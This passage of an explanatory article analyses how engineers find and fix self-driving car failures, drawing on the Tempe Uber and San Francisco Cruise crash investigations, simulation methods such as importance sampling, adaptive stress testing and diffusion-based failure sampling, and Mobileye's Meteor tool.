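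A small group can also have a high error rate by chance. Suppose a group contains 20 scenes and two errors, a rate of 10%. At the overall rate of 0.5%, about one in 220 groups of this size would have two or more errors by luck alone. Software that searches 10,000 such groups would therefore find about 45 that appear at least 20 times worse than average. Engineers can guard against this by checking whether a group still has a high error rate in logs that the search did not use.

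### Rare cases and difficult cases

Rarity and difficulty are different properties, and engineers can measure them separately. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning* for software that plans walking routes for robots, using street videos from 30 cities. They described each short episode by the objects in view, where the objects were, and how the person filming moved. If n of N episodes contain a particular feature, that feature's rarity is log((N + 1)/(n + 1)). An episode's score is the sum of its features' rarities, divided by the square root of the number of features. They classed episodes with scores in the top 5% as rare.

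To measure difficulty, they compared the software's planned path with the path the person walked, using both the average distance between the paths and the distance at the end. They called an episode hard if it was in the worst 3% on either measure, which made 4.92% of episodes hard. In these episodes, the software's path differed most from the pedestrian's, which is not always an error.

About 24% of the hard episodes were rare, and about 14% of the rare ones were hard. These figures are not quite consistent, because each set contains about 5% of the episodes and the overlap is the same, so the percentages should be nearly equal. Both are well above the 5% expected by chance, but a developer who collected only rare episodes would still miss most of the hard ones, and most of the episodes collected would not be hard.

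Traffic lights were common and hard for the Munich research van described earlier, which misread four out of 316. A developer has plenty of recordings of such scenes, so the remedy is more likely to be a better sensor, a better model, or training that gives the difficult examples more weight. But extra weight can make the software worse on other examples. When Xia and colleagues trained their software further on hard examples alone, its average path error fell by 20% on hard episodes but rose by 29% across all episodes. Mixing in random examples prevented that rise and reduced the error on hard episodes slightly more.

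A pedestrian carrying a disco ball is rare but, if Olson is right about general-purpose vision software, easy for the software to handle. This case needs at most a test to catch a later regression. The hidden officer in Austin was probably both rare and hard. A developer may have only a few recordings of such cases, and would have to stage the scene, simulate it, or keep the cars away from similar scenes until the software improves.

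Whether a situation counts as rare also depends on whose data the analyst uses. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, ran a recent end-to-end driving model on recordings from India and from bad weather in northern Europe, conditions that the standard datasets hardly cover. The model misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users mattered most. They give individual examples of these errors but no error rate.

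Xia and colleagues also looked for groups within the hard episodes. A language model assigned each failure to a type, and the researchers compared each group's mix of failures with the average. Planning errors made up a larger share than average in stops in dense crowds, as did prediction errors in encounters with scooters and cyclists. The researchers describe these links as local associations and do not claim that the groups are causes.

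### From a suspected stage to a tested cause

An engineer can assign an error to a stage by reading the log in order and finding the first wrong output. At the Austin junction, that could be the detection of the officer, the reading of the signal or the record of the command. This procedure tends to attribute errors to the earliest stage, but the first wrong output may not be the best thing to repair, because a well-designed planner should tolerate some tracking losses.

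Counterfactual replay tests the explanation. The engineer runs the same software on the recorded data to confirm that the error happens again, then changes one thing. For the Austin junction, one replay could remove the crossing vehicles so that the officer stays visible. Another could keep the vehicles but insert the stop command into the planner's input. If the taxi waits in both replays, the lost command is a good explanation. If it drives off even with the command inserted, the planner is also at fault.

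However, the recording stays the same whatever the car in the replay does. If that car brakes where the real one did not, its sensors should have a different view, and the other drivers might have behaved differently. The first changed decision is therefore more trustworthy than anything that follows, unless the engineer moves the scene into a simulator where the other road users respond.

Outsiders without the log can try to rebuild the scene from a written report. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes software that turns NHTSA crash investigations into simulated scenarios. It reproduced the vehicles' behaviour and paths with over 97% accuracy when checked against versions prepared by people. Such a reconstruction can show how another driving system would handle the scene, but not what the original car's software detected, which is usually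 what an investigator wants to know.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with a human operator in the driver's seat struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Uber gave investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) its recorded data and a playback of the sensor information, which they used to compile a timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

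| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (static) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
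| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's path |

The sensors worked, and the software detected something for more than five seconds. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal based on its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. When a class lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, the predicted path ran along the road, like that of a car or a bicycle.

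Uber had also restricted emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could change its deceleration by no more than 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, which it covers in 2.1 seconds without braking. The software first placed the woman partly in the car's path 1.5 seconds before impact, too late to stop. For emergencies beyond the limits, Uber had programmed a one-second delay in braking, during which the software checked the hazard or the operator could take over. If full braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the software would sound a warning and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

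Perception, prediction and planning all contributed. The unstable classification was a perception error, but it would have mattered much less if the prediction software had kept the woman's earlier positions. Uber later changed how its software combined sensor data and made it take the tracking history into account. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This counterfactual test is evidence that the new version would handle this scene, although Uber ran the test on its own software. Because Uber changed many things at once, the test does not show which change was responsible for the improvement.

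### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Koopman (2024) based his own analysis on their reports and describes Exponent's as a redacted 86-page root cause analysis.

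The taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman and the other car before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). It hit her at 18.6 mph, Smart Cities Dive reported. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the crash, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

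Carrier Management (2024) lists three software errors that Exponent found. The software failed to detect where the woman was. It registered the frontal collision as a side collision, so it tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. It also failed to recognise that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb. The taxi therefore moved off at up to 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet, causing serious injuries.

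The woman had fallen out of view of the lidar's object detection, but her feet and lower legs were visible to a wide-angle camera until the taxi stopped. Fox Business reported that the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. Exponent found no fault in the sensors or the maintenance. A replay could test the errors separately by correcting the collision type, the woman's position and the taxi's position one at a time. A correct collision type would presumably have been enough by itself, because the software responded to frontal impacts by stopping.

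In both the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, the software mislabeled something its sensors had registered and therefore applied the wrong rule. In Tempe, it labeled a woman walking across the road an "unknown object" and treated her as standing still. In San Francisco, another vehicle had just thrown a woman into the taxi's path, and the taxi pulled over because its software had labeled the impact a "side collision". A list of crash types would put these cases in different groups despite the similar software error. Engineers could search their own software for places where one uncertain label changes the car's whole response.

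Two crashes are too few to show that this is a common pattern. Suppose an engineer records 20 features of every scene, and each feature is independently present in half of all scenes. Three unrelated errors will share two or three features on average by chance, and each shared feature will look like a possible cause. Ten unrelated errors will almost never share even one. Investigators rarely have ten serious crashes to compare, so they have to rely on detailed logs and replay to choose between explanations.

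### Causes that the sensors do not record

The Tempe timeline covers about ten seconds, but some of the decisions behind the crash were made months earlier. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Video from a camera inside the car, which showed where she was looking, supports this part of the explanation. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact.

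The NTSB also found that Uber had assessed its safety risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, according to Fortune, and the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

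Replaying the sensor data could show that better prediction software would have braked, but not why Uber assigned only one person to monitor software it expected to make mistakes. Investigators need staffing records, company policies and interviews to explain that. An engineer who clusters failures from logs alone will tend to find technical causes, because the logs contain little else.

Quinn Emanuel's report on the Cruise crash in San Francisco identified poor leadership at the company as a problem. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying in part that Cruise had not disclosed at their meeting the morning after the crash that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigators reconstructed nearly every detail of the taxi's movements but could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff had seen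 that evening.

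## Searching for failures in simulation

Simulation lets engineers look for failures before they happen on the road. They run the driving software through thousands of virtual scenes, changing the traffic or the sensor errors each time. Random changes seldom make a good system crash, so researchers have developed search methods that steer the simulation towards crashes. A crash found this way is useful only if the simulator represents the sensors and the other drivers well enough.

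### Why random simulation wastes effort

Engineers can use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how often a self-driving car crashes when another driver cuts in front of it. They estimate how often each kind of cut-in occurs in real traffic, draw scenes at random in those proportions, simulate each one and count the crashes.

If a run ends in a crash with probability P, then N runs produce about NP crashes, give or take √(NP). The relative error e in the estimate of P is therefore about 1/√(NP), so N ≈ 1/(P e²). *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives this rule. An error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, however rare crashes are. If P is one in a million, that takes about 100 million runs, or about 63 years of simulated driving at 20 seconds per run. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

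Finding failures can take a lot of computing even for simple problems. For *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) needed 1,000 random failures of a simulated lunar lander that failed about once in 1.8 million runs. They ran the simulation two billion times, which would take a single processor core 520 days.

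Other drivers can cause crashes that no car could avoid, so engineers can't prove that a car will never crash. They have to find out which crashes are likely and how likely they are.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous scenes more often than they really occur and then correcting for this. Let x stand for everything that varies between runs, such as the other car's speed and distance. Let p(x) be the probability of x in real traffic, and let f(x) be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The crash probability is a sum over all possible scenes:

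P = Σ f(x) p(x)

Now choose another distribution, q(x), and multiply and divide each term by it:

P = Σ f(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x)

The total is unchanged, but it is now the average of f(x) p(x)/q(x) over scenes drawn from q. Engineers can therefore choose a q that makes crashes common and weight each crash by p(x)/q(x). A crash in a scene that is 1,000 times more likely under q than under p counts one-thousandth as much. The correction works only if q includes every scene in which the car could crash.

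In a small example, another driver cuts in sharply from the left in one run in 10,000 and from the right in one run in 10,000. The car crashes in half of the sharp cut-ins and never otherwise, so P is 0.0001. Random simulation would need about a million runs to estimate this with a 10% error. The table shows three choices of q, with 1,000 runs each.

| Sharp cut-ins drawn | Weight of each crash | Usual estimate of P |
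|---|---|---|
| 25% left, 25% right | 0.0004 | 0.0001 (correct) |
| 50% left, none from the right | 0.0002 | 0.00005 (half the true value) |
| 50% left, 0.001% right | 0.0002 left, 10 right | 0.00005, but about 0.01 once in 200 attempts |

All three choices usually produce about 250 crashes. With the balanced choice, about 300 runs are enough for a 10% error. The second choice misses half the risk, but this error is not visible in the results, because the number of crashes varies little between batches of runs and the estimate looks precise. The third choice gives the right answer on average over very many batches, but any one batch will almost certainly give half the true value. Occasionally, a single crash from the right will make the estimate 100 times too high.

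Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this kind of underestimate can go undetected when the disturbance follows a bell curve. Suppose a car fails when a sensor error is more than four standard deviations above average or more than three below. If engineers centre q on the upper limit, they will almost never draw an error from the lower range, where most real failures occur, and their estimate of the risk will be about 44 times too low. Arief and colleagues instead train a classifier to draw a boundary wide enough to contain all the failures, which gives an upper bound on the risk rather than an exact figure. The guarantee depends on the set of failures having a particular geometric shape.

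The ideal sampling distribution q would draw only crashes, in proportion to their real probabilities, but constructing it requires knowing the crash probability that the simulation is meant to estimate. The cross-entropy method approximates it by running a batch of scenes, selecting the most dangerous few per cent, shifting q towards them and repeating. O'Kelly and colleagues used this method to test an end-to-end driving system on a simulated highway, with rendered camera images as input. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random simulation.

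Researchers at the University of Michigan have claimed much larger gains. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, found that the other cars need to drive dangerously only at a few well-chosen moments, and that the crash estimate remains unbiased if they drive naturally the rest of the time. A follow-up study, published in *Nature* in 2023, introduced dense reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. The dense version removes the long uneventful stretches from the training data, so the software learns only from the dangerous moments.

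A University of Michigan team tested real cars in virtual traffic on two closed tracks. The method can reduce the test miles required by 99.99%, according to the university's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023). In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) reported a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times and built the method into an open-source traffic simulator with pedestrians, cyclists and construction zones.

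Speed-ups depend on how rare crashes are, so a speed-up of 100,000 times rather than 20 doesn't show that a method is 5,000 times better. Random simulation needs more runs as crashes become rarer, while sampling from a good q may need hardly any more. In the cut-in example, the balanced q is about 3,300 times faster than random simulation, and it would be 33,000 times faster if sharp cut-ins were ten times rarer. A claimed speed-up therefore means little without the crash rate. It also measures only how quickly the method estimates the crash rate in simulation, which may differ from the rate on the road.

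### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers who want to repair a car need examples of failures more than they need a probability. Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. Researchers first used it on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to a car approaching a crosswalk. It works as follows:

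1. The search software chooses small disturbances for the next moment, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed and an error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position.
2. The simulator moves forward one step, and the driving software responds as it normally would.
3. The search software loses points for each disturbance, and loses more the less likely the disturbance is.
4. If the run ends without a collision, it loses at least 10,000 more points, plus a penalty for the distance between the car and the pedestrian.
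5. Over many runs, reinforcement learning finds the disturbances that lose the fewest points.

The scoring favours likely failures by penalising unlikely disturbances. If each penalty is the negative logarithm of a disturbance's probability, the collision with the smallest total penalty is the most likely one, because the probabilities of successive independent disturbances multiply and their logarithms add. Koren and colleagues used a simpler penalty based on how far each disturbance was from the average.

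Adaptive stress testing (AST) found collisions that happened because the simulated car ignored any pedestrian who was not yet in the road. This flawed driving model was deliberately chosen to show that the search worked. The simulated pedestrians also kept walking in a straight line on average, whatever the car did, so the "most likely" collision was the most likely one for people who don't react to cars.

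*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes two practical weaknesses of AST. The method tends to find collisions that no driver could have avoided and to find the same type repeatedly, because its score doesn't reward collisions for being avoidable or new. Corso and colleagues added knowledge about driving to the score and found a wider range of failures.

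*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a version of the method that searches for scenes in which one system fails and another doesn't. Engineers can use it to check a new software release for regressions from the old one.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) looks for the whole range of likely failures. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples in small steps. In DiFS, each example is a sequence of disturbances. Delecki and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

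1. Draw disturbances at random from the assumed real distribution, run them in the simulator, and score each run by how close it came to failure. For a car, the score could be the smallest distance to another vehicle.
2. Train the diffusion model on the disturbances and their scores, and set a threshold that only the most dangerous runs meet, such as the worst 30%.
3. Ask the model for disturbances with scores between the threshold and outright failure, and run them to find their true scores.
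4. Set a stricter threshold, retrain the model on all the runs that met the previous one, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on five simulated problems. For each problem, they had already collected 1,000 failures by random simulation, so they could measure how much of the true range of failures each method found. They defined coverage as the share of true failures that have at least one generated example close by.

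| Problem | Method | Generated runs that fail | Coverage of true failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | AST | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | AST | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | DiFS | 69% | 98% |

On the lander, AST produced more failures than DiFS but missed nearly all of the range of failures, a problem researchers call mode collapse. An engineer who looked only at the failure rate would choose the wrong method for finding out what can go wrong. The same could happen in the cut-in example, where a search that found only crashes from the left would look successful.

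*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a similar advantage in a driving simulation. Up to 21% of the diffusion model's samples caused collisions. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method drew too few samples from two groups of failures and too many from a rare third group.

These comparisons require the true failures from random simulation. Nobody has those for a system that almost never fails, so the coverage can't be calculated.

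### A commercial truck planner

Researchers had tried most of these methods only on simple driving models until Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied AST and DiFS to the software of a commercial self-driving truck in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. Six of the team's nine researchers were at Stanford University and three were at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company that also supported the work.

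In the simulated scene, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. The search software could only add errors to the truck's estimate of the vehicle's position, not change how the vehicle moved. A run counted as a failure if the truck and the vehicle collided. The assumed errors followed a bell curve that widened with distance. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation along the road was 2 metres.

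Random simulation found no collisions in 2,000 runs. A simple textbook driving model collided in 40% of its runs, so the commercial planner was much harder to break. After 1,000 training runs each, AST and DiFS gave these results:

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | None found | Not applicable |
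| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 | −1,491 |

AST looks far better than DiFS on collisions and computation, but its collisions required errors that would practically never occur under the assumed distribution. DiFS found collisions with errors about as likely as those in ordinary random runs. The two methods differ by nearly 1,400 in the last column, where each step of 1 is a factor of about 2.7 in likelihood. Different run lengths can account for some of this gap, because the total grows with every time step.

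Neither collision rate estimates how often the truck would crash. Such an estimate would require weighting each collision by p(x)/q(x), as in importance sampling. The 2,000 random runs show only that the true rate in this scene, with these errors, is probably below about 0.15%. The AST rate also depends heavily on the search settings. In preliminary tests, changing only the learning rate moved it between 3% and 96%.

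Warner and colleagues examined nine DiFS collisions closely. In four, the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s² to stop in time, which they assumed it could not do. They classed the other five as planner failures because the truck could have stopped. These five are probably the most useful result for an engineer, and random simulation had found none like them. Another ten runs were near misses.

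The researchers then used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce 300 AST collisions to a few typical ones. Each collision is a list of the position errors at each moment. PCA finds the patterns that account for most of the variation among these lists, so an engineer can approximate each list as the average plus some amount of each pattern. The researchers sorted these patterns into three clusters with the k-means algorithm and converted each cluster back into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". When they fed these sequences into the simulator, the truck collided in every scenario they tried.

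The method also showed that errors along the road had more influence than sideways errors, and that influence was greatest just before the collision. An engineer could use this to decide which measurements to improve and at what distance.

The first three patterns explained only 40% of the variation, so the three typical failures leave out a lot. All 300 collisions came from a single trained AST search, which Warner and colleagues acknowledge is prone to mode collapse, so the three clusters may be versions of the same failure. The typical sequences also contained an error to the right that was not needed for the collision. That error comes from how the search software works, so an engineer who changed the truck to address it would be wasting time. The researchers didn't apply PCA to the more realistic DiFS collisions.

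Warner and colleagues also warn that the search may have overfitted to one scene. They trained it on a single cut-in and tested it on two variants in which the cut-in distance differed by 5 metres. The truck collided in all the variant runs, but this is little evidence of how well the search would work on merging lanes or junctions. They recommend training on a wider range of scenes.

They describe their bell curve of sensor errors as an upper limit, and reason that a truck whose sensors meet it should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests. But a limit on the typical size of position errors doesn't cover other kinds of error. The Munich van's software lost track of a bus directly ahead, and Uber's software in Tempe repeatedly discarded a woman's earlier positions. A bell curve of position errors would almost never produce either failure.

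### Training the driver against the search

Developers can also train driving software on generated failures. ADV-0, a method from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), trains the software together with an attacker that controls another road user in scenes rebuilt from real traffic recordings.

For each scene, the attacker proposes several paths. A quick calculation compares them with the driver's recent behaviour to estimate how much each would reduce the driver's score for safety, progress and comfort. The software then picks one at random, with harmful paths more likely, and the driver trains against it. The attacker learns from pairs of its own paths to produce the more harmful kind, with a penalty for moving too far from natural traffic. As the driver improves, the attacker has to find new weaknesses. Because the attacker targets the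 whole score, it also finds failures without a collision, such as a car that stalls at a junction.

The researchers tested the trained drivers against recorded traffic and several kinds of attack, including some that ADV-0 had not used in training. The table gives the share of simulated scenes in which the driver crashed, averaged over six training algorithms. CAT is an earlier adversarial training method.

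| Training method | Recorded traffic | Simple attacks not used in training | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 31.0% | 32.0% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 26.1% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |

The improvement on recorded traffic matters most, because training against extreme attackers could have made the driver worse at ordinary driving. ADV-0 also reduced the crash rates of two existing learned planners, from 36% to 26% for one and from 40% to 31% for the other. In dangerous scenes selected from real recordings, the near-miss rate was 63%, compared with 90% for a driver trained only on recorded traffic.

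These systems still drive very poorly. A car that crashes in 16% of ordinary scenes has many common weaknesses, and almost any varied training could help it. The results don't show how much ADV-0 would improve a system that already drives millions of miles between serious crashes.

The paper also proves that the driver's real-world score is at least its score against the attacker minus a penalty for how far the attacker departs from natural traffic. The proof assumes that real traffic stays close to the traffic model, which is doubtful for rare events. The penalty also depends on the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. With a common setting of 0.99, the penalty exceeds the highest possible score unless the attacker's departure, measured by a statistical distance called KL divergence, is below about 0.00005. The test results are therefore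 much better evidence for ADV-0 than the proof.

The method needs a realistic, interactive simulator during training, which limits how far developers can scale it. The researchers also say that extending it to camera images would be difficult.

### Whether simulated failures are real

A search for collisions will find them wherever they are easiest to produce, including where the simulator is wrong. If simulated tyres grip too little on a bend, a search could return hundreds of crashes there. Random simulation has the same error but samples the bend only as often as traffic passes through it. Engineers therefore need to check the simulator more carefully as the search gets better at finding collisions.

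Simulators differ in how much of the sensing they simulate. The truck study didn't simulate cameras or lidar and instead gave the planner a list of objects with errors added. This is fast and suits tests of planning, but it can't reveal, for example, that the camera software misses people in yellow raincoats. O'Kelly and colleagues rendered camera images, so their simulator could in principle expose such errors. But a neural network may fail on a rendered image because of a rendering flaw that a person wouldn't notice, or succeed because the rendered scene is cleaner than a real street.

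The behaviour of other drivers is harder to check. O'Kelly and colleagues trained their simulated drivers on videos of highway traffic, and point out that these videos don't show how people react to self-driving cars. If simulated drivers follow a robotaxi exactly as they would follow a human driver, the simulator may produce too few of the rear-end crashes into stopped self-driving cars that are so common in California's reports. Sun and colleagues adjust their simulator so that its overall accident rate matches real statistics. This is a useful check, but a simulator can match the overall rate while producing too many crashes of one type and too few of another.

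Some developers now use generative world models as simulators. These neural networks learn from driving footage and generate new video in response to the car's actions, so developers don't have to build each street by hand. Sun and colleagues found that such models look realistic but often get vehicle physics and the interactions between road users wrong. They also found that these errors grow as the simulation runs longer, and concluded that the models suited only short scenes. They were promoting a different kind of simulator. They also wrote in March 2025, so newer models may do better. These errors would matter a great deal in a search for failures, because the search could easily produce a collision by making another car swerve in a physically impossible way.

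World models can also speed up a search by predicting which scenes are worth running in a full simulator, as in *DreamTest* (2026). Its data also show that a library of simulated failures can go out of date when the driving software changes, even if the task stays the same. *DreamTest* took scenes that earlier researchers had recorded while training three simulated systems and reran them on the fully trained versions. In a road-following task, 518 of 5,162 results (10%) changed, with 227 failures becoming passes and 291 passes becoming failures. A developer therefore has to repeat the search after each major update, including in scenes that used to be safe.

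Developers can measure how well a simulator matches the real world by staging a sample of simulated failures on a closed track and counting how many happen there. They can also rebuild real failures in the simulator and count how many it reproduces. Warner and colleagues did neither and say that the gap between simulation and reality remains unexplored in their work. The Michigan tests checked part of this gap by using a real car on a track, so the braking and steering were genuine. But the surrounding traffic was virtual, so the tests couldn't show whether human drivers would have behaved as the simulated ones did.

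Simulation provides stronger evidence when it finds a failure than when it finds none. If an engineer can confirm a simulated failure on a track or in a recorded log, the weakness is real, even if the simulator is crude. A search that finds nothing may mean that the car is safe, that the search narrowed to the wrong scenarios, or that the simulator doesn't include the conditions that cause failures.

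No search can find a failure that involves something missing from the simulator. In the simulator built by Sun and colleagues, people wrote the list of adverse events and the condition that triggers each one, such as a driver failing to slow down when a vehicle less than 20 metres ahead is travelling at least 5 m/s slower. Sun and colleagues describe the simulator as uncovering unknown unsafe events, and it may well find combinations that nobody expected. But if the list contains no police officers, p(x) is zero for every scene with an officer in it, and changing q cannot reveal failures in those scenes.

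A precise estimate from simulation can be badly wrong if the simulator leaves out scenes that nobody described. Suppose the scenes in a simulator would cause one crash per 10 million miles on real roads, and the missing scenes would cause one per million. A perfect search would give the first figure, but the real crash rate would be 11 times higher. Running more simulations would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

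After the Austin crash, an engineer could add an officer and a row of passing vehicles to the simulator and run a search that varies their timing and positions. The search would probably find many versions of the same failure within hours, but finding it before the crash would have required someone to think of adding the officer and vehicles.

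## Turning a failure pattern into a fix

To fix a failure pattern, a developer collects more examples of it, changes the software or the places where its cars drive, checks that nothing else has gotten worse, and then counts errors on the road. Suppose a developer finds that its cars' software fails to retain a stop command when traffic hides the person who gave it, as apparently happened in Austin. One crash doesn't provide enough data for a fix, so the developer needs many similar scenes, including some in which the cars behaved correctly.

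### Collecting examples

*SMc2f* (2026) reports that a single car can record terabytes of data an hour, most of it routine, and proposes a coarse-to-fine log search. To find scenes like the one with the hidden officer, a fast filter could keep clips of every stop not explained by a red light, stop sign or queue. Slower vision software could then check those clips for a person directing traffic. The filter shouldn't rely on the car's own list of detected people, because it would then miss the scenes in which the car failed to detect the officer.

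Searching by broad category would probably not be enough. In *WOD-E2E* (2025), researchers used hand-written rules and multimodal language models to pick rare scenes for a public Waymo dataset from logs covering millions of miles. Their 11 categories include construction zones, cut-ins and special vehicles, but none is for people directing traffic. A developer can also search for poor driving, whatever the scene. Waymo's "Critic" model flags it in the logs and passes those cases to a simulator for further training, according to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025).

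People or software then label the scenes. Marking the officer's position is easy, but deciding when the car may go is harder, because the officer may have left or may have waved traffic on while out of view. The developer has to set a rule for this before labelling starts, for example that the car must wait until it detects the officer again or has asked remote assistance. Otherwise, labellers will mark similar scenes differently and the driving software will learn inconsistent behaviour.

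If the search finds only 40 scenes, the developer can stage more on a track or generate them in a simulator. It should set some of the real scenes aside before training starts, to test the repair.

### Meteor and Genario

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, announced an automated version of this process in May 2026. Its tool Meteor finds failure patterns and collects examples, and Genario generates synthetic ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, describe how Meteor works:

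1. A vision-language model describes each clip in Mobileye's collection in about 120 words and scores it for visibility, rarity and complexity.
2. Meteor examines a failure of the current driving model and proposes a cause. In one example, the model seemed to need a visible head, torso and legs to recognise a pedestrian.
3. It writes search queries for similar scenes, such as "Feet hidden by car hood", and retrieves matching clips.
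4. It runs the model on those clips and accepts the proposed cause if the model's loss, a measure of its error, is significantly worse than average.
5. It passes the clips to the driving model as training examples.

Where real clips run out, Genario recreates the failure as synthetic video and varies the light, weather, road layout and position of obstacles.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a scene that makes up one example in a million has almost no influence. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a different objective:

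min over θ of max over s of E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

θ stands for the parameters of the driving model f, s is a scenario that Meteor can describe in words, and G(s) supplies variations of it. The loss ℓ compares the model's output f(x) with the correct answer y. Meteor looks for the scenario with the worst average loss, and training then reduces that loss. Averaging within a scenario prevents one mislabelled image from taking over the training, which is a weakness of boosting, an older method that repeatedly gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong.

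Meteor's test in step 4 shows that the retrieved clips are difficult, but not why. Clips of pedestrians with hidden legs may also be darker or more crowded than average. To separate these explanations, an engineer would need clips with the same light and crowding but visible legs. Meteor can also miss a weakness that can't be described simply in words, because Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that Meteor can name.

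Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) mentions daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles and claims that the process can rapidly improve performance, but it gives no figures for the effect of the tools. It doesn't report error rates before and after training, how many proposed causes turned out to be wrong, or results for ordinary driving. The most useful missing figure is a comparison with training on the same amount of randomly chosen data. Gupta and colleagues made that comparison for their simulated indoor robot and found a clear advantage for targeted examples, so Mobileye's approach is plausible, but the size of its effect on a car is unknown.

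### Kinds of repair

A developer can also fix a failure pattern without new training data. The times in the table are rough and depend on how much testing the developer requires.

| Repair | Time to take effect | What it covers | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training data | Weeks to months | Similar scenes, possibly including some that nobody collected | Any behaviour that depends on the same network |
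| Reweighted training | Days to weeks | Difficult cases already in the data | Ordinary driving, which gets less weight |
| Explicit rule | Days to weeks | Every scene in which the software detects the rule's condition | Scenes in which the rule is wrong or conflicts with another |
| Map or routing change | Hours | The listed places | Trip times and traffic on other routes; it also goes out of date |
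| Narrower ODD | Hours | A whole class of roads or conditions | Availability of the service; the underlying error remains |

For the hidden officer, the developer could immediately route cars away from stadiums on event days, but that would leave most of the problem unsolved because police also direct traffic after unpredictable crashes and power cuts. A rule that keeps a stop command in force until a person cancels it would cover those cases, provided the car detected the command. But if the officer walks away while out of view, the car may block the junction indefinitely, so the rule needs an exception that is tested separately.

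The car could learn from new data to recognise subtler signs that an officer has finished directing traffic, such as other drivers taking turns again. In an end-to-end system, new data may be the only practical way to change this behaviour.

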